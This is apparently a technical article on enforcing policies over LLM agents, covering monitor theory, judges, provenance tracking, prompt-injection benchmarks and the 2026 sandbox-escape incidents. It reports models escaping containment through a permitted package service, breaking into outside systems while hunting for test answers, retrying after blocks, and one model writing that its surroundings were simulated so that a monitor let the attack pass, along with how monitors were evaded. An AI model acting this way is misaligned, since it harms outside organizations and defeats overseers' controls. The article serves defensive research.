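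That leaves the memory condition. We can run the gate on any finite sequence of proposals and note whether it ever intervenes. Because the gate is transparent, it lets every good prefix through, and because it is sound, it stops every bad one. The gate's memory is therefore already enough to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones.

Letting the gate make random choices does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies if the gate must still be sound and transparent with certainty. Replacing a forbidden action with a harmless one may make blocking less disruptive, but it does not enlarge the set either. Asking a person also leaves the set no larger if that person always returns an action the policy permits. Ray's theorem does not cover people who make mistakes, and it applies to P1 only if something can determine without error whether an email contains personal data.

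Schneider's clock example does not contradict Ray's theorem, because Ray's traces contain only actions that the gate can block, and it cannot block the passage of a second.

### The cap and the revocation, step by step

For P2, the gate keeps its running totals in counters, one for each combination of recipient and day. With a cap of $100 and two suppliers, A and B, a day's proposals might go as follows:

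| Proposed transfer | Sent so far today to that supplier | Total if allowed | Decision | Counter afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 to A | $0 | $40 | Allow | A: $40 |
| $90 to B | $0 | $90 | Allow | B: $90 |
| $50 to A | $40 | $90 | Allow | A: $90 |
| $20 to A | $90 | $110 | Block | A: $90 |
| $10 to A | $90 | $100 | Allow | A: $100 |
| $1 to A | $100 | $101 | Block | A: $100 |
| $5 to B | $90 | $95 | Allow | B: $95 |

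The blocked $20 does not count toward A's total because that money never moved. If the gate counted proposed transfers instead of completed ones, it would wrongly refuse the $10 transfer that follows. The next morning, a transfer to A uses a new counter that starts at zero, so the gate never has to reset an old one. The date must come from a trustworthy clock, because an agent that could choose the date could give itself a fresh counter.

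The theoretical model handles actions one at a time, and real software has to do the same. If two transfers of $60 to A arrive together and the gate reads the total for both before updating it, each passes the test and A receives $120. In Khan's experiments, agents requested several consequential actions at once, so the gate should check and update each counter in a single uninterruptible operation.

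P3 needs only one bit of memory. The bit starts at 0, and while it is 0 the gate allows emails and transfers. When the user revokes access, the bit changes to 1, and from then on the gate blocks anything the agent tries to send. P3 has the same form as Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file, except that the revocation replaces the read.

### Why a gate cannot guarantee a later confirmation

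Suppose the assistant proposes an irreversible payment under the confirmation rule. If the gate blocks it, the gate is not transparent, because the assistant might have been about to confirm. If the gate allows it, the assistant may never confirm, and the gate cannot take the money back. More memory would not help, because the correct decision depends on what the assistant does next. Ray's Proposition 1 uses this example to show that a gate on irreversible actions can enforce strictly less than an edit automaton, which could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived.

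A policy writer can often get most of the benefit from a different rule. The simplest change is to require approval before payment instead of after. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object. An unapproved payment then breaks the rule at the moment it is made, and the gate needs to record only which payments have approval. The paper also warns that detailed rules of this kind may rely on parts of the record that an attacker can write to, so the approvals have to come from a source the attacker cannot reach.

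The limit can also be measured in actions, such as requiring a confirmation within ten actions of each payment. After nine other actions, the gate would block everything except the confirmation. The agent could then do no further harm, but it might never confirm. Schneider describes a similar rule for a shop that has taken a customer's money. The monitor can block everything except providing the service, but it cannot make the shop provide it.

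If confirmation has to happen, it is better to build it into the payment tool, so that one request makes the payment and confirms it. The tool's design then guarantees the confirmation. More generally, Ligatti and colleagues found that monitors can enforce more rules when something else already restricts what the program can do. For example, a compiler may have added code that closes every open file before the program exits.

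### Checking the policy before using it

A policy language that can express more rules is not always better, because someone has to check the rules for mistakes. A basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything. Suppose an operator writes a rule to block transfers to a recipient once the day's total has gone above $100 and then fallen below $50. P2's totals never fall, so the rule will never block a transfer, and the operator may think the rule protects them when it doesn't.

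Ray shows that no program can perform this check for every policy if the language allows two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters and a list of instructions form a Minsky machine, which can carry out any computation. A policy could therefore run one instruction of a chosen program each time the agent acts, and block the agent if that program halts. Checking whether the policy ever blocks anything would then require determining whether the program ever halts, which no general method can do. The gate can still enforce the policy easily, because it only has to run one instruction per action.

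For caps and revocations, the check is possible. Ray proves that it is in PSPACE, which means that the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, although it might take a very long time. The proof relies on two simplifications:

- **Large totals are interchangeable.** With a cap of $100 and whole-dollar amounts, a checker needs to distinguish only the totals from 0 to 100 and "more than 100". Because totals never fall, one that has passed the cap stays there. This leaves 102 cases instead of infinitely many.
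- **One recipient can stand for all.** Each recipient's counter follows the same rule and ignores the others, so if any recipient's transfers could break the cap, a checker can find the violation by examining a single recipient.

These simplifications work only if counters never fall and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, not with each other. The second restriction is easy to break by accident. For example, "Never refund a customer more than the customer has paid" compares two totals that only rise, but their difference can rise and fall, so it acts as the kind of counter that causes the trouble. A gate can easily enforce this rule by tracking the two totals, but if a language allows such comparisons freely, there is no longer a guarantee that a tool can check every policy written in it. The restricted language can still express spending caps, daily quotas, login before access, and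 a ban on sending after revocation. These cover a lot of what operators want from a gate, so the restricted language seems the better default.

A rule that passes this check can block something, but it may still miss the cases that matter. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule is triggered by a bank transfer and requires the user to confirm it if the recipient is outside the user's family. Ray classes such rules as enforceable gates, as long as software can answer the conditions without error. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for robot agents caught about 71% of the hazards. The theorem covers only violations of the rules as written, so it gives no guarantee about the hazards they missed. A rule can also respond by asking a language model to examine the agent's plan, in which case the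 outcome depends on the model's judgment.

### The same idea applied to tokens

A gate can also act before an action is complete. Constrained decoding applies a rule to each token as the model writes it. The rule is usually a grammar, a formal description of which texts are well formed, and it can specify the required layout of a tool call, for example. Here the trace is the sequence of tokens, and a bad prefix is a text that no further tokens can make well formed.

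At each step, the decoding software works out which tokens would leave a good prefix and gives all the others a probability of zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and picks a token. For example, when a tool call reaches the amount of a transfer, the software might permit digits and forbid letters. This used to slow models down considerably when the grammar was complex. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports computing the set of permitted tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, with overall speed close to that of unconstrained decoding.

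Like Ray's gate, the software must be able to recognize good prefixes. This is routine for an ordinary grammar but can be much harder for rules about what a program means. *ChopChop* (2025) treats this harder case as deciding whether at least one program that starts with the text so far would satisfy the rule. The confirmation problem also has a counterpart here, because the software guarantees that any finished text is well formed but not that the model will finish.

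When a gate blocks an email, nothing happens, but when the decoding software forbids a token, the model writes something else. Suppose a grammar permits questions to the user, and emails only to approved recipients. The model starts an email with probability 60% and a question with probability 40%. After starting an email, it gives 99% probability to a recipient who is not approved and 1% to one who is. After starting a question, it would write a well-formed one 90% of the time without the grammar.

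With constrained decoding, the model still starts an email 60% of the time, because a valid email is still possible at that point. The software then blocks the recipient the model would have written, and the email goes to an approved person for whom it was not meant. If the software let the model write freely and discarded every malformed result, emails would make up only 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.36), or about 1.6%, of what remained. These numbers are invented, but *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two methods can give different results. They can differ because, as *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, permitting a token shows only that some valid continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write it. For consequential actions, it is therefore safer to let the model name any recipient and have a gate refuse the request if that recipient is not approved.

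Even when constrained decoding works as intended, it guarantees the form of an output but not its meaning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, had a small model write database queries under a grammar that accepted any name as a column. In one test, all 90 queries were well formed but referred to a column that did not exist. They solve this by updating the grammar while the model writes, so that it permits only names that exist at that point. In their database tests, this raised the share of queries that returned the right result from 76% to 100%. The model still has to choose the right name from those permitted. Similarly, a grammar can ensure that a transfer names a real account and a whole number of dollars, but the money may still go to the wrong person.

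## Rules that depend on meaning

A gate can enforce P2 and P3 exactly, because it needs only some running totals and one stored bit. P1 forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list. Ordinary code can look up the recipient, but it can't reliably tell whether the message contains personal data. It can find text formatted like a phone number, but "the tenant who had the operation in March" may identify someone without any such pattern, and a street address may be a customer's home or the company's own office. Ray assumes without proof that only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal data. This seems reasonable, since a proof would need an exact definition of personal data and people disagree about borderline cases.

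### The best trade-off a judge allows

The gate blocks the email when the judge's score reaches the threshold. A false alarm therefore stops a harmless action, and Ray calls this a false block.

Ray's Theorem 2 gives the best possible trade-off between misses and false alarms, meaning the lowest false-block rate that any rule can reach at each miss rate. It covers a single decision based on fixed information, such as the judge's score, and assumes that the gate does not influence the cases it receives. The theorem applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933. The lemma also shows that a rule can reach this lowest rate by first blocking the cases whose evidence is most common among violations relative to harmless cases.

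Suppose a judge gives every email one of three labels (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Share of violations | Share of harmless emails | False blocks per violation caught, if both kinds are equally common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 60% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Low risk | 10% | 70% | 7 |

Blocking only the high-risk emails misses 40% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. Blocking the medium-risk ones too cuts the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-block rate to 30%. An operator who wants a miss rate of 25% can block every high-risk email and a random half of the medium-risk ones, for a false-block rate of 17.5%. No other rule based on these labels can reach that miss rate with a lower false-block rate, because any such rule only sets what share of each label to block, and this one starts with the label that has the fewest harmless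 emails per violation.

Catching the last few violations requires blocking many emails that don't break the rule. A miss rate of 5% requires blocking half of the low-risk emails as well, which brings the false-block rate to 65%, and a miss rate of zero requires blocking everything. Only new information, such as a customer database that shows whose address appears in the email, can improve this tradeoff.

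Small miss rates also add up over a long task. If an agent attempts 20 violations and the judge independently misses each with probability 10%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the agent instead sends 20 emails that each have a 5% chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one violation gets through is about 10%.

The operator needs examples of violations to choose a threshold. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control, which scores a set of known violations and sets the threshold low enough to keep the average miss rate on new ones below a target. The guarantee holds only if the new violations statistically resemble the examples. The operator also needs enough examples, because with fewer than 19 known violations, the only way to meet a 5% target on a single decision is to block everything.

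### How 23 judges performed

Ray tested 23 judges on the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark that plants instructions in material an agent reads. Users' legitimate requests made up 97 of the instructions, and attackers' goals made up the other 35. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Larger models were not consistently better, and no judge significantly outperformed Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model that scored 0.81. But the sample was too small to show that the judges were equally good.

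With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibration procedure blocked everything for all 23 judges, because it calibrated on only half of the 35 violations, which was too few. With a 10% target, Gemma missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

These results may understate how well a judge can do inside a gate. The judges saw only an instruction, with no tool call or record of what came before, and some attackers' goals look harmless out of context. In a separate test, Ray gave three judges pairs of cases with the same action and wording, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that ignored the source would score 0.5. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.5, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.56, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.97. The 7-billion-parameter model also had an AUROC of 0.98 on P1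 itself, though on a small set of examples that Ray had put together.

### Why the figures can fail in use

An agent that meets a refusal often tries something else, which breaks the theorem's assumption that the gate doesn't affect later cases. Two assistants can behave identically without a gate but differently after a block. One gives up, while the other rewrites the email and may propose another violation. To let no violation through, a gate has to keep blocking the second assistant, and it will stop more harmless emails in the process. Ray proves that no analysis of ungated runs and judge scores can always tell such assistants apart, so the operator has to run the agent with the gate switched on.

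Ray did so with a small open model as the agent, over 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of the agent's attempted actions. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

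Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had sometimes worked. Each gated run was matched with an ungated run of the same task and attack. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the other judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so its overall benefit could easily have been chance. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to agents changing course after a block. Some of them may be noise, since the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between two runs of the same episodes.

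Calibration assumes that violations in use will resemble the examples, and an adversary can make that assumption false too. Someone who controls part of what the judge reads may be able to make a violation look harmless without changing the action. When Ray altered the text given to 11 of the judges, eight missed significantly more violations, and their miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

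If the operator knew the most an attacker could add to the miss rate, they could compensate by calibrating to a lower target. For example, with a 10% target and an attacker who can add at most four percentage points, calibrating to 6% would restore the guarantee but cause more false blocks. However, a successful attack gives only a lower limit on how much an attacker can add. Ray lists how to verify an upper limit as an open problem.

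### Whether a theorem rules out robust guardrails

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that guardrails will always be open to such attacks. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The argument has three premises:

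1. An organization's policy divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones, and its guardrails must block the forbidden ones.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces a longer one.
3. Guardrails are computations. The proof models them as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.

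Vassilev then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, using the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter. If the checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt and a very large n, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so it is much shorter than n bits. Yet according to the proof, no program that short can output that prompt. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement once n is large enough. Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any policy, and gives a similar argument for models that accept prompts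 of limited length.

The contradiction is sound, but the conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow from it. The checker cannot prove how long a program must be to output a given prompt, but a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" has infinitely many forbidden prompts, and one line of code enforces it perfectly. It would be a poor policy, since it would block historians and miss synonyms, but it fits the premises. The search in the proof also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes there is some way to recognize them.

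The conclusion may still be true of policies about meaning. Vassilev gives a separate reason to think so, because language is ambiguous and one request can have both innocent and harmful readings. This argument is empirical, and Ray's altered texts are evidence for it. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, continuing to update the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, which is good advice with or without the theorem.

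Vassilev also counts approval workflows and policy engines among the guardrails that the result covers. But even if the conclusion about prompts is right, it does not apply to a gate like the one for P2, which never sorts prompts and refuses any transfer over the cap, whatever wording led to it. The conclusion does matter for P1, because its gate relies on a judge that reads language.

### Tracking where each value came from

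The usual way around a fallible judge is to replace the question about meaning with one about structure, as Bhattarai and Vu do by labelling data at its source. For P1, the gate would ask whether any part of the message came from the customer records. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds an entire agent around this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the design. In outline:

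1. A planner model receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted material.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a separate "quarantined" model extracts it. This model cannot send instructions back to the planner.
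4. The interpreter stores every value with tags recording where it came from and who may read it. The tags stay with the value as the program uses it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the invoice to an accountant whose address is in yesterday's email. The planner's program finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, opens the invoice and sends it. Instructions planted in the email can't add a step, because the program is already written, but they might make the quarantined model return the wrong address. If the invoice's tags restrict the customer's details to staff, the interpreter won't send the invoice to any outside address, even the correct one.

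*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives this kind of tracking a mathematical basis. In its system, changes to data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. Someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable. In the paper's email example, the policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient's address taken from untrusted text.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) summarizes CaMeL's results on AgentDojo. CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero with some models. In the main configuration, the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL. Across six configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

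Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write the whole program before seeing any of the material. That is manageable for a short task but much harder for an agent that operates a computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for such an agent contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. At 24 of those 40 branches, a language model's answer determined which way the program went. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, explains that untrusted data cannot add a path to the plan but can determine which of the planned paths the agent follows. More branches presumably give an attacker more opportunities to influence what the agent does.

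Having the whole program in advance also makes it possible to check what happens after an action. *CaMeLoT* checks plans before they run using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. It covers both safety properties (something must never happen) and liveness properties (something must eventually happen). For example, a checker with the full program can look for a confirmation after a payment, but a gate that decides on one payment at a time cannot check whether one will follow.

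However, CaMeL is hard to add to an existing agent. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which compares several defenses, leaves CaMeL out of one benchmark because CaMeL's interpreter and policies would not fit the test setup unless the researchers replaced the core of the defense.

### Rules over an agent's history

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that enforces rules without changing the agent's design. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with arrows to the later events it may have influenced. The operator writes rules in Datalog, a language of if-then statements. One rule, for example, blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Dependence passes along the arrows, much as Tether's labels follow copied data.

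The guarantee requires that every relevant action pass through the monitor (complete mediation) and that the graph record events faithfully. A missing arrow in the graph can let a violation through. FORGE accepts superfluous arrows instead, although they can block harmless actions. It treats each message from the model as depending on the entire conversation so far, so once the agent has read one untrusted web page, everything it does afterwards counts as possibly influenced by that page.

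How much this matters depends on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues compared two on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, is a strict information-flow policy that forbids consequential actions once the conversation contains untrusted content. The second, a provenance policy, asks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its recipient or target came from an acceptable source. All the agents below also had a simple prompt-based defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

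| Additional defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks counted as successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Restricting the tools available for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked every harmful call. Excluding those attacks, the last two figures fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. The two policies are therefore about equally secure, but the more specific questions in the provenance policy let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. Its completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE. The average run took 7.7 seconds with the provenance policy and 5.9 seconds without FORGE.

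### Turning written policies into gates

Many organizations already have a written policy, and some of its rules don't require tracking data. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gives an agent such a policy along with tools that carry out forbidden requests without returning an error. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that in 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on the benchmark's airline tasks, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

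The researchers wrote four gates by hand. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the reservation eligible. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled all 16 attempts correctly, while other agents handled at most one in 16 correctly. The false information had no effect on the gate because it checks eligibility against the database.

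FORGE and NOMOS have also been through the airline tasks, with language models doing much of the work of turning the written policy into rules:

| Gates | Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written (Reddy and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Hand-written (Reddy and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
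| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |

The setups differ, so the results are best compared within each row. Success rises mostly because a forbidden change to the database counts as a failure, and a blocked agent gets another chance to do the task properly. The GPT-4o mini result held up when Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with 15 new runs per task. The Gemma result is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of one point to a gain of 18. Newer models may break fewer rules and so have less to gain.

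The benefit largely disappears in the benchmark's retail tasks, where many tools already reject forbidden requests. Average success rose from 86.3% to 87.4% with FORGE and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% with NOMOS.

A gate that follows fixed rules can still enforce a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that the cancellation gate was right to block all 161 of its calls, but a gate for baggage charges was right in only 2 of 42. Because such a gate applies its rule consistently, an audit can find the fault.

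NOMOS tries to find such faults before the gate goes into use. A person first prepares a list of conditions that code can evaluate, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the cabin is basic economy". A language model then matches the policy's sentences to these conditions and to the tools they should govern. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that most attempts produced. Ordinary code then checks that each rule can work. The finished gate uses no language model and takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's claim that the user has approved something has no effect.

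The checks were necessary. One sentence required the agent to authenticate customers first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer because they were structurally defective. When Yu and colleagues switched the checks off in a separate test, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not function.

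Other mistakes show up only in practice. In a telecom example, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made during successful runs.

With the gate in place, the share of Gemma's database changes that broke the airline's rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure depends partly on a strict reading of the airline's policy, under which each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%. The gated agent made only a third as many changes to the airline's database but completed more tasks, so the improvement did not come from inactivity alone.

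These gates add little running time or cost. NOMOS takes about three microseconds per decision, while a language-model judge that read the conversation before every change lengthened runs by 74%, with no significant difference in task success. On τ²-bench, FORGE added less than 7% to running time and less than 4% to cost.

AgentDojo was a harder test for NOMOS because its tasks involve much more reading. The benchmark has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each group of tasks, and several of the clauses name things that the attacks target. That makes these results more favorable than a blind test would be:

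| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

Most of these rules check whether the user named the recipient or target of an action. Banking customers often do, but users in the Slack tasks tend to ask the agent to read something and act on what it finds, so a legitimate target looks just like one that an attacker planted. The gate can determine exactly whether the user named the target, but in such tasks that is a poor guide to whether the action is harmful.

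### Permitted harm and unwritten rules

The banking gate blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but not every payment that an attacker's instructions caused. In eight of 288 attacks, the Gemma agent sent money to someone already in the account's transaction history, which the policy allows. The Llama agent did the same in 11 of 140 attacks and sent $41,250 in total. In a travel task, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request, which the written policy did not forbid either.

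Harm can also come from what the agent tells the user. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded blocked attempts, the attacks that still succeeded against FORGE worked through the agent's final reply, which the monitor did not check.

A gate offers even less protection when the policy's author never wrote a rule down or the compiler missed it. The NOMOS compiler produced candidate rules for only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retailer's twelve. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiled rules omitted. FORGE also requires an operator to set the policy in advance, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot recover a condition that the policy leaves out.

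A language model could instead write a new policy for each request. A system called Progent does this, and Yu and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks with the Gemma agent. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and the other to pay a bill saved in a file. Neither request names the account, so a policy based on the request alone cannot specify it. NOMOS blocked the attacker's account in both tasks. In the second, it also blocked the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

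## Containment failures of 2026 and what they tested

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had reached the real internet and broken into other organizations' systems. Most of the models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The laboratories had switched off their products' usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so containment depended mostly on the boundary around the test environment.

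### A permitted service as the way out

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could fetch files from the internet. In July, agents escaped through that service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test.

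According to OpenAI's technical report, the network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly on July 9, and the agent then went through the package service. The isolation therefore depended on that service forwarding only legitimate package requests, which made the service part of the gate. By the standards of Anderson's panel, it was a poor choice for this role because it was a third-party product for distributing software, not a small, verified program. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but such tests have the same limits as the panel's tiger teams.

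This failure shows how easily an operator can wrongly believe that a gate is correct and that mediation is complete. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem assumes both conditions, so the failure doesn't contradict it. "No internet access" was true of only one route, and the agents had another. To rule out indirect routes, an operator has to check what each service available to the agents can itself reach.

OpenAI is moving high-risk code into virtual machines with two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still use, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The second layer helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Two firewalls that both trusted the same package service would have failed together. OpenAI also plans to have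 its own models attack these boundaries regularly, because research systems change quickly and the changes may open new gaps.

### A boundary that was never closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on, so the models did not have to break out. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access.

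These incidents provide no evidence about whether isolation works, because there was no isolation. The fault was in the configuration, and someone could have exposed it by trying to load a public web page from inside the environment and seeing it appear. Toyoda and colleagues' guardscope makes a check of this kind before every run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to:

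- block internet access by default and confirm the block before each evaluation;
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision;
- check that the exercise has a solution;
- state in the prompt which systems and actions are in scope;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the run proceeds.

Anthropic wants the prompt to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and in these incidents it was false. Some of the models concluded that the real systems they found must be part of a simulation.

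Explicit limits can change a model's behavior a great deal. In a later assessment, Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7 from points in the transcript of its incident. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of reruns, although many of those actions only read data. The figure fell to about 23% when researchers added a banner to the system saying that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firm prohibition from the user. OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its ChatGPT product could cut its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Such instructions take almost no effort to add, so leaving them out was a mistake, but they do not replace a gate.

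### Monitors that did not cover the tests

Before July, OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. It later found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The evaluations also ran without OpenAI's auto-review system, in which a second model examines certain tool calls before they run. That system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

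Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes another replay, using an expanded system with activation probes as its first layer. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. Both replays probably overstate how well the monitors would have worked live, because OpenAI had used findings from its investigation to improve detection of this kind of behavior, and because agents in a recording can't react to being watched.

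A live case from September is better evidence, though it is only one case. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside researchers found ways for agents to avoid the monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

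Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Even its special search in July missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as those four.

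Anthropic has since built a classifier that runs during evaluations and checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment, or for unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, the software blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The system is therefore a judge connected to a gate, and it can misjudge a call. Ending the task is a sensible addition, since Ray's experiments suggested that an agent may find another route after a block. Likewise, when Anthropic's researchers simulated blocks in one incident, the model often tried a similar action again.

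The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in Anthropic's recorded incidents. Results were much more mixed for two monitors that Anthropic had built for other purposes: Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor that reviews transcripts afterward, mainly for sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Result from the offline monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
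| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The 1% figure is the most worrying. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor, itself a language model, treated the attack as permitted. When researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This doesn't contradict Ray's result that extra information never worsens the best possible trade-off, because this monitor used the information badly. In OpenAI's incident, the agents often described plainly what they were doing, so their reasoning helped the monitors. Operators can't count on that, so it seems wise to score the actions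 both with and without the reasoning.

### Alerts that did not stop the run

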